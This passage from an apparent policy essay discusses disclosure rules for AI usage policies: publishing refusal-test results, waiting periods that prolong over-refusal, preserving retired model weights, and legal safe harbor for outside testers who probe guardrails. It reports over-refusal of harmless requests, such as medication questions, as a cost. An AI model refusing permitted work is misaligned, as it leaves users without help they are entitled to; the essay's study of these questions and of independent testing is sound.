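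Companies already publish some tests of this kind. In its election update, Anthropic reported that two models scored 95% and 96% on a political test, and it released the method and data so that others could repeat it. It was also working with three outside organizations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression. Companies could also publish such results before a rule changes, though this would be harder.

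Delay is the biggest drawback of requiring disclosure before a policy change. If a model wrongly refuses 100,000 harmless questions about medication every month, a 30-day waiting period before a fix means about 100,000 more wrong refusals. Publishing detailed results could also show attackers where a safeguard is weak. Regulators could exempt corrections of over-refusal and let companies withhold the most sensitive details, but the exemption would give companies a reason to label every loosening of their policies a correction.

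Exempting small changes would bring back the original problem unless the exemption limited their combined effect. For example, a company could be allowed to loosen its rules without publishing test results until refusals on a subject had fallen by 5 points since its last published results. If each change lowered refusals by 3 points, the company would have to publish before making the second one.

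### Access to retired models

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Preserving the weights does not by itself allow outsiders to test the models.

Keeping every old model running all year would tie up expensive hardware. A company could instead bring each one back for a week every year and let approved researchers send it requests. Engineers would still have to keep old software working. Some retired models may also give dangerous answers that newer ones refuse to give, which is a good reason to limit access.

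To show what users received, the company would also need to save the system prompt, filters and age settings. Researchers could compare the restored version's replies with ones they had saved earlier to check that it was the right one.

### Protection for outside testers

Current contracts make some of the most useful tests risky for researchers. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" but allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", and sending a fixed set of risky requests could count as either. Anthropic prohibits deliberately bypassing its guardrails without authorization. It also bans requesting a depiction of a sex act, so a researcher who checks whether Claude refuses erotica breaks the rules by asking. Sending the same forbidden request from several accounts to rule out differences between them could breach another clause.

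Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in 2024, under which companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. The EU code already contains a version of this, in which signatories agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. That promise concerns severe risks, so it probably wouldn't protect a study of love scenes.

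Companies reasonably worry that someone writing malware will claim to be a researcher. Requiring researchers to register with them would help, but a company that knows which accounts belong to researchers could give them a more careful model than it gives everyone else. Researchers could instead register with a university or regulator, which would reveal their identity only if the company suspended their account.

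### The risk of vaguer rules

Disclosure duties could make policies less informative. If every change to the text requires notice, tests and a justification, a company has a reason to write rules so vague that they never need changing. The rule "Do not use our services for harmful political activity" could stay the same even if the company went from a total ban on campaign letters to almost no restrictions within a year.

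Such duties would also most burden companies that write precise rules. A law that applied only to a company's main policy would have required Anthropic to justify dropping its specific clause on targeting, but let OpenAI define "political campaigning" freely in a help article.

Regulators could avoid much of this by asking companies which uses they allow rather than how their policies are worded. A company would have to state, for example, whether it lets people use its model to write a truthful letter tailored to one voter, and report when the answer changes. Some companies would answer "it depends" to nearly everything, but regulators could require them to name the condition. Researchers could send the model the same request to check whether its behaviour matches the company's answer.
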